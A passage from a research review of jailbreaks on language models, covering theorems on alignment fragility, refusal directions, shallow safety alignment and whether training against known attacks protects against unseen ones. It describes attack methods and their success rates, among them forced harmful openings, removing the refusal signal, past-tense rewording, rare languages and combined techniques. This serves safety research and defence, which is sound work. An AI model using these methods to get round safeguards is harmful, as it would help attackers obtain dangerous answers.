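| 4 | 88 | 0.005 | over 99.9 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 0.7 | over 99.9 |
| 7 | over 99.9 | 99.3 | over 99.9 |

The middle case is a counterexample to conserved fragility within the theorem's framework. If training lowers α and leaves the two parts unchanged, the ill-behaved part has less weight after every prompt than it did before training, so no input becomes more dangerous. A successful prompt still exists, as the theorem requires, but it has to be longer. The theorem also allows the last case, in which training displaces fragility, making the model safer without a prompt but much less safe after two hostile sentences.

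The guaranteed lengths are also only upper bounds on the shortest prompt that works. If the bound falls from 4.3 sentences to 1.7, the model may not have become easier to break, because a one-sentence jailbreak might already have existed.

### Does alignment make bad behaviour easier to reach?

Wolf and colleagues report some preliminary evidence that training raises β. They could not extract the ill-behaved part of a model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on statements that expressed an unwanted attitude. They used the stand-in to write prompts, then measured how much its predictions differed from the tested model's as the prompts grew longer. In their theory, this difference starts near ln 1/α and at first shrinks by about β with each sentence, so its slope gives an estimate of β.

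For Llama 2 13B before alignment, the estimate was between 1 and 2. It was about five times larger for the chat version, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This may mean that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt, which Wolf and colleagues leave as an open conjecture.

The comparison has another weakness besides its use of stand-ins. The chat model's prompts separated the hostile sentences with special markers of the kind that divide a user's turns from the model's, while the unaligned model's prompts used line breaks because the markers had no special meaning for that model. The formatting probably matters, since the chat model resisted prompts with line breaks well enough for the researchers to use it as the well-behaved component in another experiment. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore come from the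 markers.

In a more direct test from the same experiments, the unaligned model gave unwanted answers after a single hostile sentence, while the aligned chat model still gave only acceptable ones and needed about three hostile sentences before it gave unwanted answers. With Meta's default safety instructions added, it took about one more. So even if β had risen, the aligned model was still harder to break with these prompts. The tests covered two attitudes, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the researchers judged each answer by its first sentence, so the results may not apply to detailed instructions for making a weapon.

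West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, present a broader version of the conjecture as an opinion. They argue that a model must learn what is bad in order to learn what is good, and that the more cleanly training separates the two, the more easily an attacker can swap them. An attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could do this by shifting those numbers in a fixed direction, an idea related to the refusal directions found in language models. In their view, an attacker who can only write prompts can still use a long enough prompt to amplify any bad behaviour that remains after training, but training that removes more of this behaviour also sharpens the contrast that attackers exploit.

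The evidence West and Aydin cite for this dilemma is the work of Wolf and colleagues, so the paradox adds no independent support to the conjecture. Being better at identifying what is bad might also help a model recognise disguised harmful requests.

Another of their examples is more convincing. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence about the war in Ukraine so that it justified Russia's attack, but it readily turned a sentence that justified the attack into a neutral one. An attacker could collect many such pairs and reverse them to train a second model that turns neutral text into propaganda. The better ChatGPT is at removing bias, the better this training data will be. Here, better alignment could help an attacker, but the harmful text comes from the second model, and the attacker doesn't have to jailbreak ChatGPT.

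### Assumptions behind the theorem

In theory, a model can always be split into two parts. Wolf and colleagues suggest sorting the sources of its training text into well-behaved and ill-behaved groups and treating each group as a part. The other conditions are harder to meet. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved after every prompt and remain distinguishable from the rest as the text grows, though the difference can shrink slowly. Safety training that taught a model to return to good behaviour after several hostile sentences might leave no part that stays ill-behaved after every prompt.

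The main evidence for the split is that simple classifiers distinguished desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy using the model's internal activity. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that its probabilities divide into two parts that behave as the theorem requires.

The weight α also has to be above zero. Language models normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so training is unlikely to make a harmful sentence impossible. But a tiny chance of one harmful sentence doesn't show that the model has a persistent ill-behaved part. α could also be far smaller than these estimates. If ln 1/α were 1,000 and β were 5, the guaranteed prompt would be about 200 sentences long.

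Every real model has a maximum prompt length, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limit could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But at their estimated values, the limit would have to be a few sentences, making the model useless for reading documents. Even with a limit below the length at which the proof guarantees a jailbreak, a shorter jailbreak might still exist.

A prompt that exists may also be hard to find. The prompts in the proof come from the model's ill-behaved part, which attackers can't access directly, but the experiments suggest that they can use a fine-tuned stand-in instead. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long prompts from the ill-behaved part would work. In one experiment, they estimated β at 20 and the variation between prompts, σ², at 50. With those values and an α within their range, five sentences would be enough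 for a 90% chance of success.

### A proof without personas

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove a similar result by dividing the prompt, rather than the model, into two parts. The concept is the information the attacker wants, and the query is the wording around it, which is all the attacker can change. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, and that rewording can shift the probabilities of the model's answers by up to a fixed distance. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold.

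Suppose that only a share q of the possible ways to distribute probability among the answers is safe from every such rewording. If training makes a model at most g times as likely to end up with one of these safe distributions as a random choice would be, a successful jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 1 − gq. With q at 1% and g at 10, that probability is at least 90%. With g at 100, the lower limit is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues argue that q is small in practice because there are so many ways to word a harmful answer. But safety training is meant to make g large, and the theorem doesn't limit how large it can get.

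Su and colleagues' own experiments show how much a model can improve while the theorem's assumptions still hold. Safety training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier version, even on harmful requests, where the earlier version may give harmful answers. For harmful requests, they instead penalised the model for moving too far from the earlier version's response to the same request plus a safety reminder. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the success rate of all 11 attacks in HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, and reduced the average from 42.0% to 37.0%.

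The ordinary training had a less even effect. It reduced the average success rate from 44.5% to 42.0%, but five of the 11 attacks succeeded more often, by up to four percentage points. These differences are small and might be due to chance, but if they are real, the training shifted some fragility from certain attacks to others while reducing the total.

### Filters outside the model

None of this rules out a filter that blocks harmful answers. Wolf and colleagues analyse one outside safeguard, in which the system writes n answers and returns the best-behaved one. The guaranteed prompt then grows by (ln n)/β sentences, so writing 100 answers when β is 5 adds only 0.9 of a sentence. But this system must return an answer even if all 100 are bad, while a filter can return nothing. If a filter caught every harmful answer, the whole system would have no ill-behaved part for a prompt to bring out.

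*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can be locked quickly but take a long computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on widely used but unproven assumptions in cryptography.

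The theorem shows only that some language models have no fast and reliable prompt filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior of the model in their proof is contrived, since it has to extract hidden puzzles from prompts and obey them. They also exclude filters as powerful as the model, because a developer who could build and trust such a filter would have little need for the untrusted model.

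A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters that run longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. An explicit recipe for a nerve agent seems closer to the easy case.

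In narrow uses, an outside check can give a guarantee that holds for every prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a system with a second, "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject, such as tax. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so no wording can influence it. The system accepts an answer only if its probability under the main model is not too much higher than its probability under the guide. In the simplest version of the calculation, the probability of giving a particular answer of N tokens (words or parts of words) on each attempt is at most e^(kN) times its probability under the guide, where the developer chooses k. If the guide gives a 100-token recipe a probability of e^−500 and k is 1, no prompt can raise the chance of that exact text above e^−400 per attempt.

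The guarantee covers each exact wording separately, and a harmful answer has a huge number of possible wordings. It also requires a narrow subject, which a general assistant lacks. Even so, it shows that a developer can sometimes limit what an attacker achieves without knowing the jailbreaks in advance.

### Attackers who combine skills

Real developers rarely have such guarantees and must decide where to concentrate their defences. Wu, Zhang and colleagues model this decision as a game in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026). An attacker hides a harmful aim with a combination of skills, such as role-play, metaphor or a rare language. The defender divides a fixed budget c among the combinations, and each combination's share determines the chance of catching it. The attacker then chooses the combination with the weakest defence.

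If defending one combination of skills gives no protection against any other, the best defence against an attacker with a single aim is to spread the budget evenly. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − c/M, where c is the budget and M is the number of combinations. For example, ten skills used one at a time give ten combinations, so a budget of 5 stops half of all attacks. Used two at a time, they give 45 combinations, and the same budget stops about 11%. Used three at a time, they give 120, and it stops about 4%. When attackers have several aims, the defender does even worse, because the best strategy is then to spend the whole budget on the most common aim.

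Wu and colleagues analyse a more realistic game in which combining skills makes the answer less useful, since the attacker must extract the information from, say, a metaphorical poem in Zulu. Suppose each added skill leaves the answer 70% as useful as before. With the same budget of 5, the attacker's expected gain is 0.35 with one skill, 0.44 with two and 0.33 with three, so two is best. They prove that a finite number of skills is best whenever usefulness eventually falls towards zero. Defenders can therefore ignore extremely elaborate disguises. They also prove that increasing the defender's budget brings diminishing returns.

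Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal defence in their basic game is deception. The system appears to accept a particular combination but returns a harmless, useless answer. Attackers mistake this for a weak point and concentrate on it, so the defender can concentrate there too. In the example with a single aim, one unit of budget would then stop every attack, however many combinations there were. This works only until attackers notice that the answers are useless, which people who test the code or instructions they receive might do quickly.

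In the basic game, when defences don't transfer, the chances of catching each combination always add up to c. This total is a conserved quantity, like the capped resource in Carlson and Doyle's theory. But Wu and colleagues assume the fixed budget, while Bode's integral follows from how feedback works. They cite the cost of computing and training data, the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the persistence of jailbreaks. These are good reasons to think that defence is limited at any given time, but not that the limit is permanent.

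The conservation law fails if defences transfer between pairs of skills, even when the budget is fixed. Suppose the 45 pairs fall into five groups of nine, and a defence against any pair also works fully against the rest of its group. A budget of 5 then covers all 45 pairs, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 89% to zero. Wu and colleagues allow for limited transfer in their more realistic game, but only experiments on trained models can show how much transfer occurs.

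## What does safety training change inside a language model?

How widely a patch protects a model depends partly on what the model learns from it. A model that learns to recognise harm should refuse a harmful request in many disguises, but one that learns to recognise only a single disguise will still answer requests disguised in other ways. Researchers first tried to tell these cases apart by varying the prompts they gave to models, and later by measuring and altering the models' internal activity.

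### Two early explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker might tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. This worked for 22% of 32 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, but for only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting.

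The second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from far more varied text than it learns its refusals from, so it may understand a request in a form that safety training never covered. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests when they were written in a common text encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them, so in this case the weakness appeared as models became more capable.

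Wei and colleagues also found signs that one patch was narrow. The role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded 75% of the time there but never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so it may have learned to reject the style of the prompt rather than harmful content. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested still succeeded.

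Researchers still use both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to predict that attackers can succeed by combining techniques that a model resists separately. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis, but says the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. Almost any successful jailbreak fits one of the two explanations after the fact, so they do little to help a developer predict which other attacks a patch will stop.

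### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more specific explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with a longer apology it fell to 2.1%. A developer could therefore make this model look fairly safe by changing only the opening words of its answers.

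Qi and colleagues tested whether real safety training does this by pairing the 330 requests with harmful answers. At each token of an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and its base version. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

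Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely without making it hard to obtain. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the rest alone, the answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

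The researchers then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests. In half of these cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. Ordinary harmless requests in the training data helped preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supplying 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
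| Automated search for added text, first test set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automated search for added text, second test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changing how the model samples words, first test set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changing how the model samples words, second test set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training data contained only forced openings, yet the other two kinds of attack also became less successful. We would expect this if all three work by getting the model past its usual opening. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and none of its scores on five other tests changed by much more than a point.

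### Why later words learn less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. Language models tend to continue a text the way it began, which the researchers call autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has started, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so it learns little from the later words.

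Standard training raises the score of the correct next token more when the model predicted it poorly. If the model gave that token a probability p, the direct push on its score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 for a surprising first word with p = 0.05 and 0.01 for a later word with p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves later positions almost unchanged if the base model is nearly certain about them. Real models are less certain, and the average probability of the later tokens was about 0.5. That would weaken the push without removing it, so the theorem describes an extreme version of what happens.

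If Lyu and colleagues are right, harmful text should also work as an attack in the middle of an answer. They let Llama 2 begin a refusal, inserted a harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. After further training on ordinary refusals, the attack succeeded 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the passage's length. Training on forced harmful openings cut the success rate by more than half at every length, to between 18% and 34%, though they describe this as poor transfer. Training on inserted passages reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%, and also cut the success rate of an automated search for added text from 34.5% to 2.5%.

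In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the unfinished parts of safety training token by token. They list the tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and find that most are punctuation, formatting and common words. The list alone proves little, because each model's probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

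Their intervention is better evidence. While Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they lowered the scores of these tokens in proportion to the difference between the two models. The success rate of attacks that force a harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention exaggerates a change that safety training had already made, so the result suggests that training had moved the later tokens in the right direction but not far enough.

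Bach and colleagues then added a similar penalty to training. The success rate of attacks with longer forced openings fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most a point.

Forced openings and inserted passages require control over the model's answer, which someone typing into a chatbot doesn't normally have. Most jailbreaks work through the prompt, and the process that leads the model to refuse is more relevant to those.

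### A signal that many attacks suppress

A language model represents the text it has read as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depends heavily on a single pattern in these numbers. Researchers find this pattern by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. The difference is called the refusal direction, and the refusal signal is how strongly the activations point in that direction.

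Removing the signal means subtracting its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activations. For example, suppose the activations are just two numbers, (5, 5), and the signal's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The signal's strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the strength is zero. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the signal from four models in this way. The models answered between 1% and 2.5% of plain harmful requests before the removal and between 60% and 92% after it.

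Many jailbreaks seem to do something similar through the prompt. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) examined successful attacks on three models. The attacks came from two kinds of automated search, from a second language model that rewrote requests, and from templates written by people. All four types tended to shift the model's activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual strength for harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working.

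That test is not conclusive, because adding the signal can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Restoring it might therefore block an attack that had worked in some other way. The test does show that a strong enough signal can override very different jailbreaks.

### Learning to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues used this finding to design a form of adversarial training. They recalculate the refusal direction every four training steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it shifts as the model changes. In some of the training on harmful requests, they remove this direction from every layer and still train the model to refuse, so it has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. They also train the model on harmless requests without removing the direction, and they don't remove it after training.

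The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. None of the attack prompts appeared in either kind of training.

| Attack success rate on Llama 3 8B (%) | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for added text | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| Evolutionary search | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
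| Templates written by people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Direct removal of the signal | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |

Adding more examples of refusal made almost no difference to this model, while removing the signal more than halved the success rate of the two strongest prompt attacks. On Mistral 7B, ordinary refusal training also helped, cutting the rewriting attack's success rate from 69.7% to 43.4%, but the new method cut it to 21.8%.

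Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and its rate of answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones hardly changed. Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. The method needs only about half as much extra forward computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it doesn't require a search for attacks.

Some of the prompts that still succeeded did so by getting the hardened Llama to switch to Italian or a colloquial form of English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from a much narrower range of language, and they recommend using more varied examples. This looks like mismatched generalisation again, this time because the repair itself was based on too narrow a range of language.

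### Building several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that current models are fail-open, because losing one signal is enough to disable refusal even though other features also contribute to it. The term comes from engineering, where a fail-open lock releases when the power fails and a fail-closed lock stays shut.

Their method repeats the removal up to ten times. In each round, they find a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests with every direction on the list removed, while keeping its answers to 4,700 harmless requests close to the original ones. The next round starts from the retrained model.

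To check whether this produces real backups, the researchers removed all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 1% of harmful requests. In a comparison version, each round of training had removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Removing all ten from that version led it to answer 97%. The backups vary in strength, however. Only three of the ten directions could make the model refuse nearly all harmless requests when added individually, and the last five were barely active on harmful prompts. A fresh search of the finished model also found a direction whose removal led it to answer 17% of harmful requests.

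Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Coalson and Hong had used five of the six kinds, on separate requests, to choose which round's model to keep, so those attacks were not fully held out. They ran the sixth, the automated search for added text, directly against each finished model, and its success rate fell from between 17.5% and 59.5% to between 1% and 3%. The best rival defence averaged 2.1% across all six kinds. Its difference from 1.6% could be due to chance, but it refused more harmless requests.

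The models still lost some usefulness. On average, their conversation score fell from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10, and the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that they answered fell from about 92% to 80%. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and none was specially trained to reason before answering. Coalson and Hong warn that reasoning models may refuse by different mechanisms.

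The new training made forced openings much less effective on average, but they still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, the model on which ordinary jailbreaks succeeded least often. Giving a model more ways to recognise a harmful prompt evidently doesn't always teach it to stop once it has begun a harmful answer.

### Do all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that jailbreak methods do not all work through the same mechanism. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on new examples of familiar methods. When the researchers tested a probe on a method left out of its training, its accuracy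 was often no better than guessing.

The useful features also seem to be partly non-linear, so the strength of a single direction doesn't fully capture them. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to push activations towards refusal on plain harmful requests. Without a push, the five models complied with 21.0% of these requests on average. Pushing with a linear probe, which looks for one direction, reduced this to 15.2%, and pushing with a small neural network reduced it to 4.8%.

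These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. A role-play prompt and an encoded request could affect the model in different ways before both weakening the refusal signal, so a probe trained on one may miss the other. A probe may also have learned the style of particular attacks instead of the reason they work. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features might exist that their probes could not detect.

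The difference between the routes matters most to developers when a repair addresses only one of them. Strengthening the refusal signal should help against any attack that suppresses it, but it may do little when the model fails to recognise that a request is harmful.

### Which mechanism predicts displacement?

If safety training addresses a cause that many attacks share, its protection should extend to attacks it did not include. Both the deeper training and the removal of the refusal signal reduced the success of attacks that neither had used in training. If training only teaches a model to reject a narrow surface cue, the model should remain vulnerable to attacks without that cue. Claude v1.3's defence against role-play is an example, and there is no reason to expect that rejecting one style of prompt would make a model less safe against another.

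If alignment is shallow, a model should remain fragile in the later parts of an answer, where it still behaves much like its base version. Later training could also shift the fragility, because if refusal depends heavily on a few opening tokens, any training that changes those tokens may weaken it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise harmless conversations, and its rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how far training could change the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%. Gemma's rate hardly changed even without the limit. This training wasn't a patch, but a patch that taught a model to begin its answers more agreeably, perhaps to reduce over-refusal, might have the same effect.

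A patch might make refusal depend more heavily on one strong signal, the refusal direction. This would stop ordinary jailbreaks but make the model easier to break for anyone who could suppress that signal. Coalson and Hong's results count against this for the defences they tested. They removed the signal from four models under five defences, identifying it in two ways. In all 40 cases, the defended model answered fewer harmful requests than the original did.

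Their main experiment contains one possible case of displacement, which none of these mechanisms predicts. Continuous adversarial training, a defence that trains a model against small changes to the numbers representing its input, raised the rewriting attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 11% to 31%. This was the only increase among 150 comparisons of a defended model with its original, covering five defences, five models and six attacks. The rise is too large to be explained by the choice of 200 requests, but the attack searches for new prompts on each model and may have found better ones by chance.

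## Does training against known jailbreaks protect against unseen ones?

Training against known jailbreaks usually gives some protection against unseen ones, but how much depends on how different the new jailbreak is from those in the training data. New prompts that use a known method differ least, altered or combined versions of known methods differ more, and wholly different attack families differ most. When researchers have measured the same model before and after training, attacks from unseen families have nearly always become less successful or stayed about the same. A few have become more successful, but the largest increase did not recur when two other teams tested the same defence.

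### One example of each strategy

Developers could respond to jailbreaks quickly if a single example were enough to block the strategy behind it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six strategies in *Rapid Response*. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Another hides the harmful request in a task such as completing a computer program. The other four are telling the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, escalating gradually over a conversation, and writing the request in a cipher.

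For each jailbreak strategy, the researchers showed a language model one successful example and asked it to write about 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. They used these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones to fine-tune a filter that reads the user's input. They patched only this filter, not the three models it protected (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

The average attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on altered versions of those strategies. One altered version replaced a Caesar cipher with Morse code, and another encoded every message in an escalating conversation. The filter had learned from an example of every strategy, so Peng and colleagues didn't test it on an unfamiliar strategy, although they call the altered versions "out of distribution".

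When the researchers trained the filter on the original six examples alone, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. When they used all the generated prompts, it was about 1.3%, even though some of the prompts were faulty copies. A filter built from text-matching patterns cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the trained filter did.

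The experiment held out no strategy from training, so it can't show whether other attack families became easier to exploit. They could have in principle, because the fine-tuned filter replaced an earlier version.

### A change of tense

Much smaller changes can defeat a model's safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned requests such as "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" into questions about how people made one. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any rewording produced a harmful answer. These are the results for five of the models they tested, with GPT-4 as the judge.

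| Attack success rate (%) | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 |

Repeated attempts account for only part of the increase, since a single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The filters around OpenAI's o1 models had a similar gap, blocking an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense versions.

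Researchers used adversarial training to harden the model R2D2 against attacks that automatically search for text to add to a request. This training did not make R2D2 safe against requests reworded in the past tense. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the same model without the training, so their result can't show whether the training had any effect, good or bad, on how the model handles past-tense requests.

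They then tried to patch this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. To limit over-refusal, they also included ordinary conversations in the training data, in varying proportions. They tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests.

| Refusals in the training data (%) | Past-tense attack success (%) | Refusals of borderline harmless requests (%) |
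|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The patch transferred well to new requests in the same tense. The lightest version removed about two thirds of the weakness and raised over-refusal by three points. The next version removed all of it, but the patched model refused more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off. They did not test the patched models on the future tense or on other attack families, so we don't know whether the patch also protects against other attacks or makes the models more vulnerable elsewhere.

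*PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the gap to safety training data that consists mostly of refusals in the present tense. This can't be the whole explanation, because future-tense requests should then work about as well as past-tense ones, but they worked less well on every model in the first table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about the future, or that the training data may contain more future-tense requests.

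The weakness was still present more than a year later. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 harmful requests about subjects such as fraud, exam cheating and homemade guns in Nigeria. They wrote each request in English and Hausa, in several time frames. Attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time in the past tense, 60.0% in the present and 42.8% in the future. The present-tense rate is far above those in the earlier study, probably because the requests were different and often less extreme. Only the differences between tenses are therefore comparable across the two studies. The lower success rate in the future tense than in the present is further evidence against an explanation based only on present-tense training data.

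Translation into rare languages was a very effective jailbreak in 2023, succeeding 79% of the time on GPT-4 in one study that Said and Sani cite. In their own tests, GPT-5.1 still answered safely less often in Hausa (30.8%) than in English (45.4%). Gemini was about equally safe in both languages, and Claude was somewhat safer in Hausa. Said and Sani suspect that developers had trained their models on the earlier attacks. If so, developers had partly closed the language gap but left the tense gap open. The study tested each model at one point in time, so it can't show whether closing one gap widened the other.

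### Combining known attacks

Attackers can combine familiar methods in ways that safety training didn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and reported that combining techniques raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The attacks gave the model the role of an expert, asked it to rate its own confidence, and asked for a table contrasting harmful and harmless answers, supposedly for teaching.

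| Elements used | Categories of harm in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Contrast table | 1 of 7 |
| Contrast table and expert role | 2 of 7 |
| Expert role and confidence rating | 3 of 7 |
| Contrast table and confidence rating | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

The reported 71.4% is therefore five categories out of seven, and the 14.3% is one out of seven. The paper describes each element as ineffective alone, but the table contains a separate result only for the contrast. The request for a confidence rating appears in all of the more successful attacks, so it might have worked nearly as well by itself. According to the paper, several demands at once overload the model's safety reasoning, but establishing this would require separate tests of all three elements. The experiment also tested only one version of the model, so it provides no evidence that earlier patches made combinations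 more effective.

Combining methods doesn't always help the attacker. In Said and Sani's tests of GPT-5.1, translating a present-tense English request into Hausa raised the success rate from 38.3% to 70.0%, and putting the English request in the past tense raised it to 83.3%. Doing both raised it to 85.0%, only one more success in 60 than with the past tense alone. On Claude, past-tense requests worked slightly less often in Hausa than in English.

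Training on separate methods may also protect against their combinations. Several of Peng and colleagues' altered attacks combined methods, such as the escalating conversation in cipher, and their filter had learned from examples of both escalation and ciphers. The filter improved more than 15-fold on altered attacks, which suggests that developers don't need to train on every possible combination.

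### Leaving out a whole family

A stricter test leaves one attack family out of the training data, measures how well the defence handles it, and repeats this for each family. Results for filters vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. It caught at least 99.9% of the attacks from each of four left-out families, with no false alarms. However, these attacks all have the same goal, so a new one may be easier to recognise than a new way of disguising harmful requests, which can have many different goals.

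*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports much weaker results for detectors that look for unusual changes in how predictable a prompt's text is. The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold using all but one family of attacks, then tested it on the family they had left out. Average F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were between 0.45 and 0.51. A detector that caught half the attacks and had half its alarms correct would score 0.5. These detectors can only block prompts, so the weakness that remained was there before they were added.

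*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. The researchers trained separate versions on different kinds of harmful prompt.

| Harmful prompts in the training data | Attacks rejected, on average (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3 | 11.1 |
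| Automated search for added text | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| All three kinds | 96.6 | 10.1 |

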